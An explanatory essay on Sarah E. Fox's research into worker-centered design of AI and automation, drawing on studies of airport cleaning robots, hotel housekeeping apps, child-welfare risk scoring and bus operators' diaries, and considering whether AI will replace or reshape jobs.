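# Sarah E. Fox on giving workers and unions a say in AI design and deployment

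## Who is Sarah E. Fox, and what is the argument?

Sarah E. Fox is a researcher in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design them to suit people. She argues that workers, often through their unions, should help decide how employers design, buy, introduce and govern AI. She directs the Tech Solidarity Lab at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and Northeastern University (2025) listed her as an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon when announcing a talk she was to give that November. The lab studies why organizations bring AI and automation into waste management, care, hospitality and transportation, and how this affects frontline workers, who deliver services directly, such as cleaners, housekeepers and bus operators. Her research also covers office jobs. For *The Future of Tech Labor*, Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025), with Fox as fourth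 author, interviewed 44 labor organizers in the US tech industry, including engineers and product managers.

Fox has put the argument most compactly in the abstracts of two talks, one at Stanford in November 2024 and the other at Northeastern a year later. The wording is nearly the same in both. People who promote AI at work expect it to remove monotony and raise productivity, while many workers and their advocates see a threat to "good jobs", the kind with meaningful work, adequate pay and health benefits. In the abstract that accompanies Stanford University's *(Re)Working AI* (2024), Fox traces the disagreement to "a fundamental distance between those whose interests are prioritized in the development process" and the people who end up using the technology. Working people should therefore have a voice in its creation, implementation and governance. (At Northeastern the middle word became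 "integration".)

Fox calls this approach worker-centered design, which means designing workplace technology around workers' needs, knowledge and wellbeing, with workers taking part in the decisions. She describes its aims as cooperation, autonomy and fulfillment as well as productivity. She also points out that researchers in her field have long had methods for involving workers in the design of a single system, but know much less about involving them across the whole life of a technology, from procurement, when an employer chooses and buys it, to the rules that govern its use.

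### The steps of the argument

Written out as a chain of reasoning, the argument has four steps, and the two abstracts do not contain all of them.

Fox's argument starts from the claim that workers know things designers miss. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Partner with Mass Transit Operators for Better Technology* gives an example from a yearlong diary study that Fox and a colleague, Nikolas Martelaro, ran with transit operators in the United States and Canada. Several operators wrote about lane centering, a driver-assistance system that uses cameras to find the lane markings. A bus is so large that the system beeps constantly, so they switch it off. A specification sheet would not have revealed this problem. Fox concluded that drivers are interested in well-designed assistance but that "it needs to be designed with transit workers at the table." Kang and Fox had the same purpose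 in *Stories from the Frontline*, which sets cleaners' accounts of floor-cleaning robots beside the descriptions that managers and engineers give.

The argument also depends on the claim that workers' interests differ from management's, because workers' knowledge alone would justify only hiring a few bus drivers as consultants. The abstracts imply this difference, since they describe someone's interests taking priority over users', but Fox does not name management there. She is more direct in an article with Akridge in the *Anthropology of Work Review*. They use the term "neoliberal automation" for a driverless future that would degrade bus operators' dignity and devalue their labor, and they report that transit workers reject automation "framed by austerity and displacement".

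A further claim is that consulting workers without giving them any power may change nothing. Neither abstract states this, but one can infer it from Fox's choice of partners, because a researcher who thought that asking workers was enough would have less reason to go through their unions (though unions also offer a way to reach drivers). Other researchers do make the claim. *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (2026), a study of designers' workplaces, warns that participatory exercises can become "participation washing" unless they connect to worker organization and collective bargaining.

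Collective bargaining is negotiation between a union and an employer that ends in a binding contract on pay and conditions. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) gives the example of the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement, which bars employers from requiring writers to use AI and from using AI-generated text to cut their credit or pay. A consultation could have recorded that writers wanted these protections without obliging employers to provide them.

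Fox explicitly concludes from this that worker participation should run from procurement to governance. This makes practical sense because many employers buy their software ready-made, so a design workshop held at the workplace comes after the important choices. A worker whom the vendor consulted two years earlier also has no say over how a supervisor now uses the data. The National Science Foundation, which funds Fox's current project, describes a plan to include workers' perspectives at every stage: "design, deployment, and oversight."

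The argument's weak point is the word "voice", because it is unclear from the abstracts whether it means a survey or a veto. Akridge and Fox come closer to a veto when they write of "democratic control over technological change", but they present this as the transit workers' vision. How to give "voice" legal force is a question of labor law and policy.

### The union origins of participatory design

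The idea that design is a matter for unions predates Fox. It comes from participatory design, a tradition in which the people who will use a system help design it. The tradition is rooted in Scandinavian union projects. Bauhaus Dessau dates the first, with the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers Union, to 1971–73. A Swedish project, DEMOS, followed in 1975–79 and a Danish one, DUE, in 1977–80.

The central figure in Norway was Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist who had helped develop SIMULA, the first object-oriented programming language. According to *Bringing Design to Software*, Nygaard worked with union leaders and members to create a national codetermination agreement, which set out the unions' right to take part in decisions about the design and deployment of new workplace technology. In the decades that followed, a series of projects looked for the best ways for system designers and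 worker organizations to work together.

These projects opposed "managerial prerogatives". *Worker-Centered Design* (Fox, Khovanskaya and colleagues, 2020) takes the phrase from Pelle Ehn, a Scandinavian design researcher, and uses it for management's claim to divide and control labor chiefly to accumulate capital. Technologists and trade unions in fields from medicine to graphic design defended the value of skilled work against this claim. Ehn's book, *Work-Oriented Design of Computer Artifacts*, draws on DEMOS and a later project, UTOPIA, to promote what he called the collective resource approach, which widens the design process to include trade unions.

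Researchers have long worried about how well this approach would work outside Scandinavia. In *The Collective Resource Approach*, Kraft and Bansler asked about its relevance to the United States. They described it as an attempt to empower unions and workers locally by exploiting the Scandinavian economies' need to keep improving their technology. Ehn's chapter *Scandinavian Design* adds the legal setting, which included codetermination arrangements, health and safety legislation, and employee representatives on company boards. Ehn notes that these were still market economies, where unions faced much the same pressure to rationalize work as unions elsewhere. But the Scandinavian unions had legal rights when they faced it. American researchers can adopt the workshops and prototypes more easily than they can reproduce those rights.

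### The 2020 workshop paper

*Worker-Centered Design* is where Fox and seven co-authors, among them Jodi Forlizzi and Lilly Irani, tried to restart this tradition for a different economy. It is a short proposal for a one-day workshop of 20 to 25 people at CHI, the main conference in human-computer interaction, and it reports no findings. The workers in it are mostly a long way from a Norwegian metal shop: ride-share drivers, people doing piecework on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, contractors who screen violent material for social media companies, recyclers of electronic waste. The organizers put five questions to the field:

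1. How can researchers reduce the social and environmental harm that technology production does to the workers involved in it?
2. How can they design for "good" jobs?
3. How can they contribute to coalitions that already exist?
4. How can they get enough money to study large and scattered groups of workers?
5. How can they inform policy that directly affects the conditions of digital labor?

The passage on good jobs matters most for Fox's later argument. Fox and colleagues accept that advocates may want machines to take over dangerous or unhealthy work, but they insist that labor take part in "creating and negotiating new modes of employment". That is a bigger demand than a say over a tool's screen layout, because it covers what the job will be after the tool is introduced.

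They prefer to build coalitions by joining existing worker advocacy rather than starting new initiatives, and they are wary of designers who pose as rescuers. They cite the makers of Turkopticon, an activist tool for Mechanical Turk workers, who contested press stories of "design saviorism" and pointed to what the workers themselves had organized. The paper discusses unions mainly as history. Forlizzi later made them central in *A Vision for Centering Workers in Technology Development*, a 2024 article written with Ballantyne and Weise but not Fox. It calls for publicly funded research on AI and automation to include partnerships with workers and to consult them through their unions.

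The National Science Foundation gave Fox a *CAREER* award for a project also titled "Worker-Centered Design." The award record lists an estimated $658,622 for June 2025 to May 2030. The project covers AI in the food industry: ordering systems, kitchen robots and cleaning machines.

### A critique from close by

By 2026 worker-centered design had enough literature to attract a critical but friendly review, *Revisiting Worker-Centered Design* (Ma, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026). The reviewers include a member of Fox's own institute, and they build on earlier studies, two of which Fox co-wrote. They want to know why the approach so seldom changes anything outside the research setting, but say they do not want to dismiss it.

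They examined app-based food delivery through four lenses: how design choices shape relations between workers, what couriers' days are like, how platform companies build their software, and how politics and markets affect all of these. They drew on their own fieldwork with couriers in Europe and China, their earlier study of designers from eight platforms in five countries, other people's research, and news reports. This is a reflection on one industry by people who know it well, useful for showing how worker-centered design can go wrong but not for estimating how often it does.

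Their most original criticism is that studies usually pick one group as "the worker", and helping that group can hurt another. During a price war between three Chinese delivery platforms in 2025, discounts multiplied the orders at small restaurants. Kitchen staff on hourly or fixed wages did the extra work without a matching rise in pay, couriers raced to meet delivery guarantees, and the two groups blamed each other at the pickup counter. When platforms dropped fines for late delivery, which helped couriers, office workers with short lunch breaks complained online.

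Ma and colleagues also found that institutions redirect worker-centered projects to serve their own goals. Designers told them that DashMart, a chain of warehouse stores that the delivery company DoorDash launched in 2020, was a real attempt to give couriers stable jobs with benefits. Later investigations found tighter managerial control and less flexibility. The researchers also built a prototype map on which couriers could share good places to wait, but many couriers refused to give away their spots. Others used it to flag "difficult customers" and "unfriendly neighborhoods".

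They add that designers know too little about policy and economics. The European Accessibility Act was foreseeable from 2015, ten years before it took effect, yet when designers noticed that couriers used their phones differently by day and by night, product managers set the matter aside in favor of new features. In China, a new competitor, JD, pushed established platforms to improve couriers' benefits by offering welfare benefits to recruit couriers. Most research in the area ends with suggestions for designers, and Ma and colleagues call tools that reached workers, such as Turkopticon, "rare but notable".

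Fox's partners in the bus research are the Amalgamated Transit Union, the Transport Workers Union and the Technology Institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. Working with unions partly answers the complaint about limited impact, which Ma and colleagues blame on short academic projects and missing stakeholders. A union remains after the grant ends and can use a finding in contract talks. Unions also help with the ignorance of policy, since they regularly deal with contracts and regulation, which design schools rarely teach. They offer less protection against institutions diverting a project from its purpose. A union can object when an employer puts a tool to another use, but Ma and colleagues count worker organizations among the institutions that may divert a project.

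The argument offers no answer to the conflict between groups of workers. A union bargains for its members. Longer breaks for bus operators could mean a longer wait for a cleaner going to a night shift, and a partnership with the operators' union gives that cleaner no say.

There is also disagreement about the remedy. Ma and colleagues advise designers to present worker-friendly proposals in terms that executives already care about, such as legal risk, staff turnover and reputation. That works only while the company's interests coincide with the workers', and Fox's talk of "distance" gives reason to doubt that they do. A union contract still binds the employer when those interests diverge. But persuasion is available where there is no union, and Fox's new project may have to rely on it, because the National Science Foundation's abstract for the food-industry study mentions workers, managers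 and technology developers, but no unions.

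## What is wrong, on Fox's account, with predictions that AI will simply replace workers?

Fox and her co-authors object that predictions of AI replacing workers often skip the steps between what a machine can do and what will happen to the people who do that work now. They have studied those steps, in which someone has to buy the machine, decide where to run it and what to do with the staff, and keep it going from day to day.

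Such predictions rest on technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt to it. Scholars have recognized since at least the 1970s that this belief overstates technology's influence on society and understates the reverse, as Joyce and colleagues (2023) point out in *New social relations of digital technology and the future of work*. Yet it keeps returning, most recently in writing about automation and robots. A typical "future of work" forecast lists the tasks in an occupation, estimates how many of them software will soon do, and treats the result as the share of jobs at risk, leaving only the question of how workers should prepare. Munn objects in *Automation Is a Myth* that change happens "through identifiable actors, with certain motivations, making concrete decisions."

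A forecast doesn't have to be determinist, though. An economist who expects firms to replace clerks with software because it is cheaper is predicting a choice, and may well be right. Competition can also push every employer toward the same choice. So Fox has to show that someone made a decision and also give cases where they could have decided differently.

### Floor-cleaning robots at an airport

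Kang and Fox's airport study is such a case. From June 2020 to February 2022, they followed the introduction of four robots that scrub floors and disinfect them with ultraviolet light. The airport, in the US Rust Belt, got the robots for free in exchange for letting the manufacturer (Northfield Robotics, a pseudonym) test early software and new hardware there before selling them more widely. Kang and Fox interviewed administrators and engineers, shadowed managers, and accompanied two cleaning staff, one of them a shift manager, for half a day each. They also held two half-hour workshops with sixteen janitors in a storage room, because the managers' offices were within earshot of the break room.

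When the robots arrived in March 2020, the janitorial staff was shrinking from 79 people to about ten. The pandemic caused this drop, not the robots. Furloughs removed most of the staff, and the airport closed whole concourses to reduce the cleaning. Rehiring had begun by the time of the study but had not restored the old numbers. The janitors reported that each of them had taken on two or three extra tasks, some left by missing colleagues and some created by the robots, though Kang and Fox do not separate the two kinds.

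The robots stalled when travelers walked close to them or when a new sign blocked their mapped path. They spilled water as they stopped, and the cleaning contractor's main worry was that someone would slip. Passengers jumped in front of them or tried to ride them. Other people's decisions had created this work for the janitors, who had to radio a manager when they found a stalled robot and leave their own routes to mop up. One janitor said this added ten minutes to the routine.

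| Decision | Who made it | What followed for the cleaning staff |
|---|---|---|
| Run the robots during the day | Airport administrators | Stalls, spills and near misses among passengers |
| Change the software remotely | Northfield Robotics | Robots left their usual routes without warning |
| Train only one or two shift managers | The cleaning contractor's managers | Janitors had to call for help with each fault |

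The first of these decisions matters most for the argument. The robots worked best in quiet surroundings, and the building was nearly empty at night, but administrators put them out by day and kept them there as passengers returned. The airport's marketing team said it wanted to get ahead of competitors and reassure people that flying was safe. Janitors concluded that the robots were "just for show". The technology did not require daytime use, and a night schedule would have spared the day shift much of the trouble.

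Even the best-trained shift manager, whom Kang and Fox call Antoni, had received no training in five of the fourteen tasks on the maintenance checklist. He rarely overlapped with Northfield's technician, so he would lay an unused scrubber on top of a broken robot. If the scrubber had moved when he checked later, someone had probably come to fix the robot. The janitors suggested proper training, an app for sending a robot to a coffee spill, or employing one person to look after the machines.

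*Discarded Labor* (2021), an earlier article by Spektor, Rodriguez and colleagues, including Fox, describes what appears to be the same airport and says that a dedicated staff member already followed the robots around. The arrangement may have changed. But the researchers had by then interviewed mainly managers and administrators, and the janitors later asked for such a post, which suggests that the managers' account was too favorable.

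The janitors did not share Fox's view that replacement is a matter of choice. Most janitors in the workshops worried about their jobs, and some thought automation would inevitably end their occupation, even though they watched the robots fail every day. Administrators believed careful communication had dealt with these fears. The airport was unionized, so having a union had not by itself given the janitors a say over the robots.

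### Patchwork

In *Patchwork*, Fox, Shorey and colleagues (2023) named this extra work "patchwork", the human labor that fills the gap between what an AI system is said to do and what it does. It includes calibrating, troubleshooting and repairing machines, and it continues long after installation. The concept comes from fieldwork at two American waste-labor sites, evidently the airport and a recycling plant in the South where the same team was working.

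At the recycling plant, robots pick items off a conveyor belt. Spektor and colleagues found that people had to clean up the stream of waste before it reached the robots and catch what the robots missed. Machines broke down so often that the plant ran an average of one extra day a month to make up the time. The plant's general manager said the sorters are "really more quality-control people."

News coverage rarely shows this. Spektor and colleagues examined 179 images from 80 American articles about automation in cleaning and recycling. They found gleaming machines and posed executives, while workers were mostly absent or shown overwhelmed by trash. Fox's frequent co-author Samantha Shorey and a student looked at 50 articles on automation in recycling, and none included a worker's perspective, according to a profile by the University of Texas at Austin.

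Other researchers had noticed similar work. Mateescu and Elish studied farms and grocery stores in *AI in Context* and urged people to discuss how technology reconfigures work rather than replaces it. *The Future Is Rosie?* (Riek and Irani, 2025) uses the word "fauxtomation" for robots that look autonomous but need people to steer them or rush to them when they break. Patchwork also occurs with older equipment. Tang, Akridge and colleagues (2025) report in *At the Breaking Point* that bus operators use their own phones in emergencies when onboard technology fails.

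An employer who counts the floor a robot cleans, but not the ten minutes a janitor spends on the robot, will overestimate how much labor the robot saves. Kang and Fox did not measure how much cleaning the airport's robots did, so we can't tell from their study how large the overestimate would be, and the airport may still have saved labor overall.

### The AI failure loop

Designers often do not learn from failures like these. *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), with Fox as third author, explains why. An AI failure loop is a cycle in which low regard for workers' skills leads to poor AI tools, which then make those skills even harder to see. The researchers reviewed studies of three low-status occupations in the United States in which most workers are women: social work, home health care and school teaching.

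Their clearest example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives social workers a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decide how to handle a report of child maltreatment. The loop runs as follows:

1. **Leaders and developers misunderstand the job.** The tool predicts whether authorities will remove a child from home within two years. The law and their training require social workers to judge immediate danger.
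2. **Developers leave workers out.** They collected social workers' views only after building the model, through narrow surveys that checked whether workers had understood a short training session.
3. **Managers use the wrong test.** They compared workers with the model on the model's own target, which the workers were not trying to predict, and used the result to justify the tool.
4. **The employer makes the tool compulsory.** Workers could disagree with a score, but they feared for their jobs if they did so "too often".
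5. **Complaints count against the workers.** One recalled that feedback mostly produced an explanation of why the score was right.

Managers who take a complaint as proof that workers don't understand algorithms learn nothing from it about the job, so the next tool can be built on the same misunderstanding. The sixth failing the paper lists is that designers put the organization's needs before the workers'. In home health care, a 2022 literature survey found only nine studies that offered technology to support aides, and in seven of them aides were only one of several intended user groups.

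Hospitals and universities spent decades and millions of dollars on decision-support tools that doctors ignored, and developers then began to ask doctors what they needed. Home health aides and social workers can't ignore a tool so easily. Some teachers have abandoned AI tutoring systems, but developers and school districts tend to blame the teachers and so learn little from the refusal.

This comparison is the best evidence in Fox's work for giving workers power as well as consulting them, because developers started listening to doctors when doctors could say no. Developers may instead have listened because hospitals will pay more for a tool that helps doctors than for one that helps aides. Kawakami and colleagues also picked occupations where they had already worked, and they do not compare how employers regarded the same workers before and after a tool arrived. Their cases show how a loop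 can form, but not how common it is or how much it lowers workers' standing.

### Neoliberal automation

Low regard for workers can also make replacing them look reasonable. Akridge and Fox develop this point in *Futures of Transit Work* (2026), the source of their term "neoliberal automation". Decades of disinvestment and then the pandemic left bus operators in the United States and Canada with tighter schedules, frequent violence and less secure jobs. Critics describe the operators as inefficient and use this to justify weaker labor protections. A driverless bus then looks like the solution to a problem that underfunding helped to create. Akridge and Fox see racism in this devaluation of an occupation that has long offered middle-class wages, good benefits and union membership.

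The concept separates a machine from an employer's purpose in adopting it. A transit agency could use the same driver-assistance system to make an operator's day safer or to prepare for removing the operator. Underfunding is one possible motive for driverless buses, but an agency with plenty of money might also want them if they were safer or could run all night. The term fits adoption driven by underfunding much better than adoption for these other reasons.

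### From cleaning to office work

Roosevelt Forward's *Patchwork Nation* (2025) extends the idea to white-collar jobs. Its author seems to be one of Fox's collaborators on patchwork rather than Fox, since the essay credits the failure loop to researchers at Carnegie Mellon as though they were other people. In government offices, the author writes, staff step in to help frustrated members of the public whose questions have confused a chatbot. They also correct mistranslations in permit and benefit applications, and developers use those corrections to improve the models.

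That last detail makes patchwork seem less likely to protect jobs. The essay describes a "pre-automation" phase in which companies break stable jobs into piecework and later automate the pieces. For instance, taxi drivers became Uber drivers, whom self-driving cars may replace. Office workers could likewise end up improving "the very tools meant to replace them."

### Does the argument depend on AI failing?

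Fox does not claim that jobs are safe. In *How Augmentation-Washing Hides Labor Automation* (2025), Fox and Shorey discuss a New York Times report that Amazon had planned to automate 75 percent of its US warehouse and logistics operations, which could let it avoid hiring as many as 600,000 workers by 2033. They object that Amazon presented this as collaboration and avoided words such as "automation". The airport's managers had also said the robots would "augment" existing work. Riek and Irani also reject the argument that "augmenting rather than automating" will prevent displacement.

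The emphasis on failure is harder to defend. In a May blog post on the failure-loop paper, Kawakami (2026) wrote that in many workplaces the more immediate issue is "not displacement but failure". That is becoming less true of work done on a computer. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. *Patchwork Nation* had cited benchmarks on which AI failed at about 70% of project-management and software-engineering tasks, but figures like that go out of date within months. However, Kawakami was writing about teaching, social work and home care, and the index doesn't cover tasks such as calming a classroom or bathing an elderly person.

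An agent that succeeds on 41% of projects still falls short on most of them, and somebody has to do the patchwork of finding out which ones. But one experienced person may be able to check the output of several agents, so a firm can have plenty of patchwork and still employ far fewer people.

Employment data from 2026 are consistent with this but don't prove it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in an August paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, found employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada, according to a November report by Head Topics, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring there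 also fell in jobs with little exposure. If AI explains the American and French figures, it first affects people whom employers never hire. Fox's method would tend to miss them, because a researcher who interviews people at a workplace meets those who were hired.

Better machines should remove some patchwork. A facilities supervisor at the airport blamed many of the puddles on an algorithm that made the robots turn too often, which loosened the squeegee, and an engineer can fix that. Patchwork can also disappear because the employer gives up on the machine. Haldankar and a co-author, in a paper listed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe recycling companies moving away from sorting robots because of poor speed, reliability and grip, and using AI on its own to check quality and monitor facilities. But a more capable robot would not have fixed the problems that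 came from how the organizations treated the cleaning staff. Antoni was not told when the software was about to change, and administrators did not run the robot at night.

The case for giving workers a say therefore survives if AI works well, but it rests on different grounds. Fox's call for a worker's voice, as she summarized it for Northeastern University, does not assume that the technology fails. If a robot can clean an airport's floors unaided, the airport can use the saved hours to shorten shifts or to employ fewer janitors, and the janitors have an obvious interest in which it chooses. But the claim that the employer needs their knowledge to make the system work becomes weaker. The janitors also lose bargaining power, because workers who keep a system running can threaten to stop. This gives them a reason to negotiate while the machines still depend on their work.

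## What did hotel housekeepers and bus operators add to the design of technology?

To negotiate over technology, workers need to know what they want from it. Fox and her colleagues have explored this in depth with hotel housekeepers, who redesigned an app that shows them which rooms to clean, and with bus operators, who kept diaries about their working days. Both groups suggested new features, but much of what they wanted was more mundane, such as for managers to turn on existing settings and for transit agencies to make overdue repairs.

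### The app that replaced the clipboard

The housekeepers' app is a form of algorithmic management, which is software that assigns, orders, tracks or evaluates work, as supervisors used to do. Gig platforms popularized it, and hotels adopted it because it needs little technical equipment. The pandemic gave hotels another reason, since many stopped cleaning every room daily and had to track which guests had asked for service. Spektor, Fox and colleagues (2023) reviewed 320 sources on the subject in *Charting the Automation of Hospitality* and found little research on how such software affects hotel staff.

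Much the same team then worked with UNITE HERE, the hotel workers' union, on *Designing for Wellbeing* (Spektor, Fox and colleagues, 2023). They talked to 75 housekeepers between 2020 and 2022, all of them women and union members. Sixty-nine took part in three 90-minute workshops about a widely used app the researchers call "UpKeep" (a pseudonym). Five who knew the app especially well then each joined two one-hour design sessions.

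Before UpKeep, housekeepers got a paper list and cleaned the rooms in whatever order suited them. Most of the participants' hotels had set up the app so that housekeepers could no longer choose the order. Under some settings, they had to push a 400-pound cart from floor to floor, or leave their "station", the block of rooms that one person always cleans and knows well. The app also recorded other people's mistakes as theirs. One housekeeper said the front desk sometimes entered a request an hour late, and she got in trouble because she seemed to have ignored it.

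The housekeepers did like some of the software's features, though. They could log an occupied or trashed room and come back later, message a supervisor about missing linen, and check their "credits", the points that count toward the daily limit in their contract. Their mixed reactions fit the argument of *From Rhythms to Stop, Drop and Roll*, another study of hotel housekeeping, that software's effect on workers' discretion depends partly on the point at which it enters the work.

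### What the housekeepers proposed

Spektor and colleagues grouped the proposals under three aims. One was self-efficacy, or control over one's own tasks. The housekeepers wanted to be able to change the order of their rooms, and to mark a room as impossible to finish and give a reason. If the reason was missing supplies, the app would send a request for each item to whoever could provide it.

For the housekeepers, transparency meant knowing why an assignment had changed and whether a supervisor had read a message. They suggested read receipts and a digital bulletin board with the news they would otherwise hear at a morning meeting.

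The housekeepers' proposals on workload came from a problem with checkout rooms, which guests have just left. One housekeeper said that after four days without service, the bathtubs are black and nobody can clean the room in the usual 30 minutes. UpKeep didn't distinguish these rooms from others. The housekeepers wanted each assignment to show the days since the last cleaning and the travel time from the previous room, so that a supervisor could alternate hard rooms with easier ones.

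Supervisors could use the app to add "rush" rooms to a housekeeper's list without explanation. In the first design session, participants suggested that extra rooms should arrive as requests, which a housekeeper could accept or reject, and the researchers built a mock-up. When the housekeepers saw it in the second session, they opposed the idea. Even in a unionized hotel, they could not press "reject" without fearing for their jobs. A room that a senior housekeeper refused might also go to a junior one. One participant said, "if I don't do it, someone else has to." They settled for a right to refuse overtime rooms, where they had more real choice, and a short note in which the supervisor explained the extra room and thanked the housekeeper for taking it.

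Another mock-up avoided this problem. One participant's union contract limited the number of checkout rooms a manager could give her, and she wondered whether the app could enforce the limit. In the researchers' version, the "assign room" button turns gray when a supervisor tries to exceed it, so the housekeeper wouldn't have to file a grievance afterward. This design has a chance of working because the contract already gives her the right, whereas the reject button would have offered housekeepers a right they didn't have outside the app. By looking at the mock-ups, the housekeepers found a good reason to combine design with bargaining.

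The three aims also conflicted. A record of unassigned work, such as fetching towels for a guest who wasn't on the list, could support a grievance or an argument for a lighter quota, but a manager could use the same record to look for idle time. Status updates and read receipts would make supervisors more accountable but require more typing from housekeepers. Some participants suggested voice commands, though the researchers warn that such systems have trouble with accents. A housekeeper who reported missing supplies also made work for colleagues, who would have to "run around like crazy."

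These participants were unusually well prepared to think about the design of technology. Union leaders and analysts on the research team recruited them, and many were shop stewards, organizers or co-chairs of safety committees. Spektor and colleagues acknowledge that housekeepers who struggle with the app may need something quite different. Researchers can find ideas by talking to a group like this, but they can't learn how many housekeepers share them. The researchers also didn't interview supervisors, who might have explained why they added rooms so abruptly.

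### A setting that already existed

Every participant wanted to choose the order of her rooms. UpKeep already had this feature, but most of the hotels hadn't turned it on. Housekeepers at some hotels had already got other settings changed by working with management or through their union. These changes removed a version that showed only one room at a time and automatic assignments outside their stations.

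For *Working Together*, Spektor, Fox and colleagues (2025) spent three days in May 2023 at a unionized, mid-sized hotel on the US West Coast and interviewed 60 people, from housekeepers to managers and engineers. The hotel had used UpKeep for 15 years. Housekeepers could change the order of their rooms, and collective bargaining had produced settings meant to give workers more autonomy.

Workers still often relied on personal relationships to get things done, although the app was meant to standardize communication. Some felt torn about entering an order that would give a colleague more work. Spektor and colleagues did not measure the app's causal effects, and they describe the hotel as relatively careful and open to improvement. So we know that a union can win better settings, but not how much housekeepers gain from them or whether a less cooperative hotel would agree to them.

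A researcher who asks workers to improve the interface may be solving the wrong problem if the obstacle is a setting. Fox's demand that workers have a say both before and after the purchase makes more sense given that each hotel configures the same product differently and can change its settings later.

### What the bus operators wrote down

Fox's bus project with the transit unions began with a question about automation. For *Designing the Future of Transit Work* (Fox, Martelaro and colleagues, 2022), she and her colleagues held eight focus groups with operators from a wide range of US transit agencies. The operators praised navigation systems, safety signals and equipment that spared them some of the physical work of helping disabled passengers. But they complained that new equipment often came without enough training and reduced their contact with passengers, which many found one of the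 most rewarding parts of the job. They also had trouble imagining how an automated system would deal with a medical emergency or a fight.

The diary study came next and ran from spring 2023 to spring 2024. Tang and colleagues report that 155 operators in the United States and Canada signed up and 93 sent in entries, more than 2,000 in all. In each entry, operators answered four questions, on helping passengers, noteworthy events, equipment, and anything else they wanted to say. The researchers then interviewed 47 of the operators for 90 minutes on average.

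A report on the project, *Co-Designing Safety-Enhancing ADAS with Transit Operators* (2024), lists the main problems as harassment and assault, persistent mechanical faults, distracting screens, and having no way to report issues without risking punishment. (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems.) For their 2025 paper, Tang and colleagues searched the diaries for equipment failures and counted how many operators reported each kind.

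| Equipment | Operators reporting trouble, out of 93 | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| The bus itself (breakdown or exchange) | 45 | In some weeks, one operator had to swap buses on half of all working days |
| Fare machines | 44 | A farebox froze, so the operator let people ride free |
| Heating and air conditioning | 36 | The air conditioning worked on ten days out of 30 |
| Data terminal, the screen for schedules and alerts | 35 | The terminal took 15 minutes to start, all the time allowed for inspecting the bus |
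| Ramps, lifts and wheelchair straps | 28 | Stuck straps left a passenger unable to secure a wheelchair |

These figures count the operators who reported a problem, not how often it happened, so an operator who mentioned one bad farebox in two months counts the same as one who had a bad farebox every day. Having operators answer diary questions about equipment every evening will also draw complaints about it. Still, nearly half of the operators reported a breakdown or a bus exchange.

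The failures matter for the design of new systems because those systems go into the same buses. Some operators had alarms that buzzed all day, and one described learning to ignore them, saying "that one isn't real." Others had switched off lane centering because it was poorly calibrated for buses. If an engineer adds a pedestrian warning to such a bus, the driver may not believe it. This is a practical reason to include operators when engineers design driver assistance, as Fox insists. She also told Carnegie Mellon University that a pilot has minutes to correct a problem, while a driver has seconds.

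Electric buses are an example of the problems that can arise when a garage short of mechanics adopts new technology. Of the thirteen operators who mentioned driving them, twelve reported problems, including poor charging and a missing heater. After one operator shut down a malfunctioning bus in the routine way, it took off with passengers on board and hit four cars.

Operators did not all want the same remedy. One carried zip ties and duct tape and enjoyed fixing things. Others thought safe driving and good service were enough for one job and resented repairs as an extra duty. Tang and colleagues are therefore wary of calling only for equipment that is easier to repair. Unless agencies also pay for mechanics and training, such equipment could leave drivers with more unpaid repair work.

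The unions helped recruit these participants too. Tang and colleagues call them generally representative of bus operators in race, gender and age, but they did not collect detailed demographic information, so readers can't check this. Operators with the worst buses may also have had the most reason to keep a diary. I expect this would distort how often faults were reported more than how they were described.

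### From mock-up to workplace

Few of these ideas appear to have become working tools. Spektor and colleagues acknowledged that prototyping with workers does not always lead to anything tangible, and hoped that the housekeepers' ideas would at least prompt small changes in their own hotels. After the West Coast visit, the team drew up suggestions for the hotel's management on how to configure its software. In 2022, Fox and her colleagues on the bus project were planning a simulator to test driver assistance. Carnegie Mellon University later gave an example of what the team hoped to develop, an app that would let disabled passengers ask for help before boarding.

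The clearest changes on record are the app settings that housekeepers won through bargaining and talks with management, but even for these, nobody has published measurements of injuries, pay or staff turnover before and after the change. The Russell Sage Foundation has given $75,000 to a project that may produce better data. Fox and four colleagues plan interviews and a national survey on how algorithmic management affects housekeepers' job quality. The survey could show how many hotels let housekeepers choose the order in which they clean rooms and whether those housekeepers report better jobs, though hotels that allow this may also be better employers in other ways.

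### Will buses still need operators?

Designing better tools for bus operators makes sense only if buses will still have operators. Martelaro, Fox and colleagues (2022), in *How to Make Sense of Bus Transit Automation?*, judged it "highly likely" that transit buses and vans would continue to need skilled operators, of whom the United States then had 162,850. They did not say for how long. Martelaro also gave no date in Streetsblog's *Will Autonomous Buses Force Drivers Out of a Job* (2022), calling a bus with nobody behind the wheel "quite far away."

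Their technical case starts with the size of a bus and how close it runs to pedestrians and cyclists all day. Lidar, which measures distance with lasers, works less well in rain and snow, and some light conditions blind cameras. Software also struggles to interpret a police officer's hand signals. Under partial automation, the operator must still handle the hardest moments, but after long stretches in which attention drifts and skills fade.

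Martelaro and colleagues add that there is less safety to gain with buses than with cars. About 40 people a year die as occupants of American buses, against 23,000 in cars and other light vehicles. But a heavy bus protects the people inside it, so this comparison is of little use for judging the danger to people outside. The brief also cites the Amalgamated Transit Union's figure that bus blind-spot accidents kill one pedestrian a week in the United States.

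The point about fading attention applies only where a person has to take over. An agency could avoid the problem by improving training, as the brief recommends, or by removing the person. In one of the brief's examples, an automated shuttle at the Tokyo Games struck a blind Paralympian after its operator overrode the system. Martelaro and colleagues treat this as a failure of teamwork between human and machine, but a manufacturer could argue that the operator should not have intervened.

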